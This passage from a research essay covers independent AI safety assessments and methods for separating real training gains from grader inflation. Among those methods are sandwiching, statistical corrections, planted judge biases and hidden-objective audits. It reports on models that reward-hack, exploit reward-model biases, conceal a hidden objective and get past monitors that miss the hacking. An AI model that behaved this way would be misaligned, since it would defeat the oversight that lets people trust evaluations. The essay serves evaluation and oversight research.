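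The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its protocols cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe some of the terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Сизов (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement on its redaction rules in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

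| Assessor and company | What the assessor examines | What the company can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Information in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture. Anthropic has no veto |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected internal tests of alignment. OpenAI decides on requests for further access | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside the company |
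| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, and Transluce and Apollo can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

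OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce employee who takes part, though it doesn't pay Transluce. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had said he would grant.

METR's published reviews are evidence that an outside organisation can reach its own conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests.

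In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But it thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that review, a broader right than redacting only the preset categories it announced for the team on its premises.

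These disagreements don't settle how independent METR's judgment is. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He quotes METR's statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. People who know each other well may worry about the same risks and overlook the same ones, even when they have different employers. METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey shows that it doesn't simply defer to the company, but both could still have missed the same risk.

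Apollo's position is similar in one respect. It has worked with OpenAI on stress-testing training meant to prevent models from scheming, and on studying models that side with their grader. That experience makes the team well qualified to assess OpenAI's models, but it also means that Apollo and OpenAI may have developed some of the same ideas about what dangerous behaviour looks like.

Who chooses the tests partly determines how much overlap of judgment an assessor removes. Transluce will start with evaluations that OpenAI designed, and so with OpenAI's criteria, but it can also run some of its own tests on the available models. METR's agreement with OpenAI gives it more freedom to look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR would set its own priorities for that search, within a selected training run and the agreed access. Goodfire's work is less like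 an independent assessment because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so the choice of tests matters. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. If it has, an outside assessor who repeats the benchmark will get the same inflated score as the company. An assessor with access to the training records can at least check whether the benchmark's questions, rubric or AI judge were also used in training.

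## Designs that separate real gains from inflation

Separating graders from training reduces inflation but doesn't show how much is left. To estimate that, researchers need to compare the graders' scores with known answers, a second pool of graders, a small sample of more careful verdicts, or a fault they planted themselves.

### Known answers and held-out experts

Comparing graders' approval with known answers, as Wen and colleagues did, shows how much approval overstates a gain in correctness. Where no answer key exists, experts who took no part in training can score the system.

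This design requires people who know more than the raters, but researchers develop oversight methods partly for tasks where no such people exist. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed practising on tasks where such people still exist. In this proposal, now called sandwiching, the model is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model, and the more capable group provides the standard for judging the result. For example, people without medical training might train a model to give medical advice, and doctors would then score it. A commenter argued that the experts and their data must stay out of training completely. Cotra agreed and said the post should have stressed this more.

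*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a procedure. Non-experts work on the model until they are convinced it performs well. Experts then compare it with a model trained under their own supervision, and the researchers revise the oversight method and try again. If the non-experts also record how good they think the model is, comparing their ratings with the experts' verdict shows how far the non-experts were misled.

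The team tested a simpler version without training. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, and the other had five minutes to answer each QuALITY question, too little time to read the whole passage.

| Who answered | Correct on MMLU | Correct on QuALITY |
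|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The answer key also showed overconfidence. Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' MMLU answers, weighting them by confidence, and 84 of the combined answers had the maximum confidence of 99 percent. Only 81 percent of those were correct.

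The table covers only four people per test. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who had scored far above the others without help (84 and 89 percent), because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which strategies worked. People overseeing a system on questions nobody can answer would not have that advantage.

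*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) offers a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person does. Consistent with this explanation, participants in the original data who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, although people may also have had longer conversations about harder questions.

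Recchia and colleagues chose questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, which few participants could answer alone. Each person received four questions, and the model's answer was right for exactly three of them. After talking to the model, the 192 participants were right 71 percent of the time, less than the 75 percent they would have scored by always accepting its answer. Showing people arguments for both options helped when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

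In a second study, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Those who also received AI-written research suggestions were right 73 percent of the time, and the others 74 percent. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. A sandwiching experiment should therefore compare the oversight method both with unaided people and with accepting every model answer.

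### A recent version with simulated people

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, replaced most of the human participants with AI models. In their task, a user who wants a website chooses between options to steer a model towards a detailed list of requirements. A hidden document, based on a real website, defines what the user wants. DeepSeek-R1 played the user. A Qwen model played the expert and checked what share of the hidden requirements the result met.

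With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method raised this share from 0.359 in ordinary conversation to 0.554, a relative gain of 54 percent. But Google's own coding tool scored 0.464 without asking the user anything, so the method's relative gain over that tool was only 19 percent. Zhou and colleagues also hired one real non-expert for ten cases and found that scores rose as the interaction went on.

They then used reinforcement learning to improve the model that asks the questions. One version learned only from the simulated user, with a penalty for questions the user didn't care about, and its average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536. Another version's reward also included the expert's score, the same measure used in the final test, and it reached 0.559. Only the first version was trained without the expert's score, so its gain of 0.009 is better evidence of what non-expert feedback can do. But on three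 parts of the document not used in training, its average fell from 0.500 to 0.487, although it rose slightly when GPT-5 did the rest of the work.

### When no expert knows the whole answer

Sandwiching requires expert time and works only while experts outperform the model. Cotra suggests that a method which has worked in several fields, with people of different skill levels, would probably keep working when the model becomes slightly better than the best experts. Sandwiching can't test that prediction, because no expert would be skilled enough to score the result.

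Experts who can't give the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. A heart specialist, for example, might not know what is causing a patient's symptoms but be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) derives an unbiased estimate of a system's accuracy from such partial labels and combines them with a smaller number of full ones. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A system that gives the ruled-out answer 10 percent of the time is wrong about 30 percent of the time, so it is about 70 percent accurate. If experts mostly rule out obviously wrong options, which the system rarely chooses, this calculation will overstate its accuracy.

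### Two pools that each train and grade

When trusted answers aren't available, a second pool of people can reveal part of the inflation. In a crossed design, the developer recruits pools A and B separately and gives them separately written instructions. Each pool's raters train one copy of the same base model. New graders from both pools then score both copies and the base model.

Let G(A, B) be the gain of the copy trained by pool A, as graded by pool B. The overlap effect is

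[G(A, A) − G(A, B) + G(B, B) − G(B, A)] / 2

This is how much larger a copy's gain is when its own pool grades it than when the other pool does, averaged over the two copies. If pool A's feedback produces a better model, G(A, A) and G(A, B) rise by the same amount and the increase cancels out. A pool that adds a fixed amount to every trained copy's gain also has no effect on the result. A pool that uses a wider range of marks does affect it, so researchers should first put both pools' ratings on a common scale.

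Any bias common to both pools also cancels out. In the earlier example with 16 answers per question, shared bias had a variance of 0.5. Suppose 0.3 of that is specific to each pool and 0.2 is common to both.

| Grader | What the grader's rating has in common with the training rating | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| New grader from the same pool | Quality, common bias, pool-specific bias | 1.68 |
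| Grader from the other pool | Quality, common bias | 1.34 |
| Grader with unrelated errors | Quality | 1.12 |

The overlap effect is 1.68 − 1.34 = 0.34, but the inflation is 0.56. The other 0.22 points of inflation are part of all four gains, so the design can't detect them. The overlap effect can also be larger than the inflation. If each pool disliked exactly what the other liked, the overlap effect would be 1.12, twice the true inflation.

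Bansal and Maini's experiment with GPT-4o and Claude used a crossed design with one AI model in place of each pool. With people, the design requires two sets of training feedback, two training runs and many ratings. If each of the four gains is a win rate based on 1,000 independent comparisons, the overlap effect has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call a full training run for every reward model "prohibitively expensive". As a cheaper test, they had reward models pick the best of up to 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions. On a programming test, many of the reward models eventually picked worse answers as the number of options grew. A developer could make a crossed design cheaper in the same way, by training one reward model per pool and having both pools grade the answers each model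 picks.

Frick and colleagues also ran some full training and had Chatbot Arena visitors judge the resulting models. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, an existing benchmark, tended to produce less popular chatbots. Selection tests could fail similarly, so a developer should check at least a few of the tests' results against full training.

### Correcting a cheap grader's pass rate

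A developer may be able to afford careful verdicts on a few hundred outputs but not on tens of thousands. The few hundred can show how often a cheaper grader errs, and the developer can use those error rates to correct the grader's pass rate. As before, let s be the share of good outputs that the grader passes and f the share of bad outputs that it passes. The true share of good outputs is then

(measured pass rate − f) / (s − f)

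This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They call s the test's sensitivity and 1 − f its specificity.

Suppose training raises the pass rate from 60 to 80 percent. The grader's sensitivity stays at 0.9, but its specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.4 because the system has learned to exploit the grader's mistakes.

| | Before training | After training | Rise |
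|---|---|---|---|
| Measured pass rate | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Corrected with current error rates | 57.1% | 66.7% | 9.5 points |
| Corrected with error rates from before training | 57.1% | 85.7% | 28.6 points |

The outdated correction is further from the truth than the uncorrected figures because it treats the whole 20-point rise as real and then divides it by 0.7, the old value of s − f. Such a fall in specificity is plausible, since the graders in Wen and colleagues' experiments approved many more wrong answers after training than before. Developers therefore have to remeasure the error rates on the trained system's outputs.

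Even with current error rates, the correction may be imprecise. Suppose the developer estimates s and f from 200 good and 200 bad outputs of the trained system, as identified by specialists. The corrected figure of 66.7 percent then has a margin of error of about 12 points, which is larger than the real gain. The formula becomes less stable as s and f get closer together, so it works worst when the system has learned to fool the grader.

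### Prediction-powered inference and random audits

Prediction-powered inference combines cheap and careful verdicts without estimating the two error rates separately. The cheap grader scores every output, and specialists also score a random sample. The estimate is

cheap grader's average on all outputs + average of (specialist's score − cheap grader's score) on the sample

In the example above, the specialists' pass rate after training would be about 13.3 points below the cheap grader's, so the estimate is 80 − 13.3, or 66.7 percent. Because the sample comes from the trained system, the method works without assuming that the grader still errs as it did before training.

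The cheap verdicts are useful only if they track the specialists' verdicts. In the same example, using them before training cuts the number of specialist verdicts needed for a given precision by 42 percent. Using them after training raises that number by 12 percent, because they mostly add noise. A refined version of the method gives unreliable verdicts less weight, and would cut the number by 50 percent before training and 12.5 percent after. So when a system learns to fool a cheap grader, that grader also becomes less useful for saving money.

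The simplest alternative is a random audit, in which specialists score a random sample and the developer ignores the cheap grader. If x₁ and x₂ are the true shares of good outputs before and after training, the number to check from each version is roughly

(2.8 / (x₂ − x₁))² × (x₁(1 − x₁) + x₂(1 − x₂))

The factor of 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Detecting the rise from 57.1 to 66.7 percent takes about 400 outputs per version, or 200 hours of work for both versions if each verdict takes 15 minutes. Detecting a rise of 3 points would take about ten times as many outputs.

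Audits are less useful for rare errors. If specialists find no dangerous advice in 300 answers, up to about 1 percent of all answers could still be dangerous. Specialists would find errors with less work if they checked only the answers that users complain about or graders disagree on. But such a sample can't give the overall error rate, and it leaves out the false answers that everyone approves.

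All three methods estimate how the specialists would rate the full set of outputs. If the specialists also overrate confident prose, the corrected figure will still include that part of the inflation.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Researchers can also plant a fault and test whether an evaluation finds it. They already know the right answer, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the outputs.

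Wang and colleagues tested methods of detecting reward hacking by adding known bonuses to an AI judge's scores. The bonuses rewarded certain words, phrases of blessing, a fixed format or self-praise. They defined the start of hacking as the point when two measures had both passed set thresholds: the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers with the rewarded feature. Hacking began as early as step 68 of training and as late as step 478. It tended to begin sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers than in poor ones.

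An outside AI judge can miss a planted fault. Wang and colleagues trained one model with a bonus for self-praise and another without a bonus. The self-praising model scored lower on IFBench, a test of following instructions (23.7 against 33.3), but higher on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers (10.5 against 8.5). The researchers suggest that some of the habits their models learned also appeal to that judge.

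The detectors saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonuses. The team's own detector, an AI agent that compared early answers with later ones, found the hacking in all six runs where it occurred. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined one step at a time, each missed three of the six. Because the main comparison covered only runs with hacking, it doesn't show how often the detectors raise false alarms. Each run also had only one planted bias, while a real judge has many.

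A developer can test human graders in a similar way by adding answers with planted errors to the ones they grade. If they approve 30 of 50 answers that contain a wrong dose, their false approval rate for such errors is about 60 percent, give or take 14 points. The rate could be higher for errors the model makes on its own, because training on the graders' feedback favours the errors they don't notice.

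### Looking for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic tested whole teams of investigators on a model with a planted fault. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these biases and trained it to hide what it was doing. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

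Four teams who knew nothing about this training had about three days to investigate the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to its beliefs about reward models and name more than 90 percent of the biases.

| Team | Access | Total working time | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 hours | Yes |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | 31 hours | Yes |
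| 3 | The same, but without one tool for reading the model's internals | 10 hours | Yes |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | More than 70 hours | No |

The table shows how long each successful team took to discover that the model knew about the invented biases. All three found this out from the invented documents, which made up 0.01 percent of one of the datasets they received. The fourth team identified fewer than 15 percent of the biases. This suggests that an outside evaluator who can only talk to a model may miss an objective that is clear from its training data, but one failed team is weak evidence.

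The game may have been too easy for the teams with data because the documents stated the biases outright. A real system might learn its graders' preferences from thousands of ratings, with no document describing them. The game may also have been too hard for the fourth team, because Marks and colleagues had trained the model not to reveal its hidden objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it for others to study. Marks and colleagues had used a technique that asks a model to continue a text about "the assistant" instead of answering as the assistant. It revealed information about the biases in 11.4 percent of their samples, but it almost never worked on the new model. The researchers found a feature inside the new model that became active when the model exploited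 a bias. They did not run another auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that had not been told what to look for.

Planted faults can test whether an evaluation can detect a particular problem, but they can't measure how much of a real system's gain is inflation. Researchers plant only the faults they have thought of, so an evaluation can pass every such test and still miss a bias nobody suspected.

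### A protocol for comparing two oversight methods

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an assistant that flags unsupported claims improves training on medical questions. The comparison could proceed as follows:

1. Before training, write down the claim, the main measure and the smallest difference that would matter. Here the claim is that the assistant raises the share of medically sound answers.
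2. Assign raters at random to work with or without the assistant. Use the same questions and the same number of paid hours for both methods.
3. Train three copies of the base model with each method, because results vary by chance from one run to the next.
4. Choose the final version of each copy without using the test questions. Then collect answers to 1,000 new questions from the untrained model and from each method, dividing the questions among that method's three copies.
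5. Mix all the answers, hide their sources and have new graders from the original pool mark them as sound or unsound.
6. Have specialists who took no part in training mark the same answers, with their own instructions and reference material. Include some answers with planted errors.
7. Send a random sample of the answers on which the two groups disagree to other specialists, who must cite evidence for their verdicts.

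The results might look like this:

| System | Passed by new graders from the pool | Passed by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 60% | 57% |
| Trained on unaided ratings | 80% | 66% |
| Trained with the flagging assistant | 72% | 72% |

The pool's graders prefer the system trained on unaided ratings by 8 points, while the specialists prefer the other system by 6, with a margin of error of about 4. The specialists' margin grows to about 5 points if the true pass rates of copies trained by the same method have a standard deviation of 2 points.

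The gain from unaided ratings is 20 points according to the pool and 9 according to the specialists. Step 7 helps explain the difference. If the cited evidence mostly supports the specialists, much of the 11-point gap is probably inflation. If it mostly supports the pool, the specialists were too strict, and the developer shouldn't rely on their ranking either.

At 15 minutes per answer, the specialists' main round takes 750 hours. Checking only 400 answers per system would cut this to 300 hours, but the margin of error would exceed 6 points, too wide to establish a 6-point difference. A developer with a larger budget could add a second pool of training raters to find out how much of the gap is specific to the first pool.

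### What to disclose about the graders

Readers can judge the risk of inflation only if they know how the graders are connected to the training. A report on an oversight method should therefore disclose:

- how many training raters and graders there were, where the developer recruited them, and how many people did both jobs
- the instructions and rubrics for each group, and the exact version of any AI judge used in training or scoring
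- the graders' relevant expertise, the time they had for each output, and the sources they could consult
- what the developer hid from the graders, and whether they could still guess which system wrote an output
- how often the graders passed good and bad outputs, measured separately before and after training
- how many outputs specialists checked, and how the developer chose them
- which graders, ties or uncertain verdicts the researchers excluded, and how the result changes when they are included
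- how many training runs and saved versions the developer tried, and whether the final graders' scores helped choose among them
- who paid the graders, and any business they or their employer had with the developer

Most of these facts are easy to publish because the developer already has them. The exception is the error rates after training, which require new verdicts from specialists. The example with falling specificity shows why older error rates can't be used instead.
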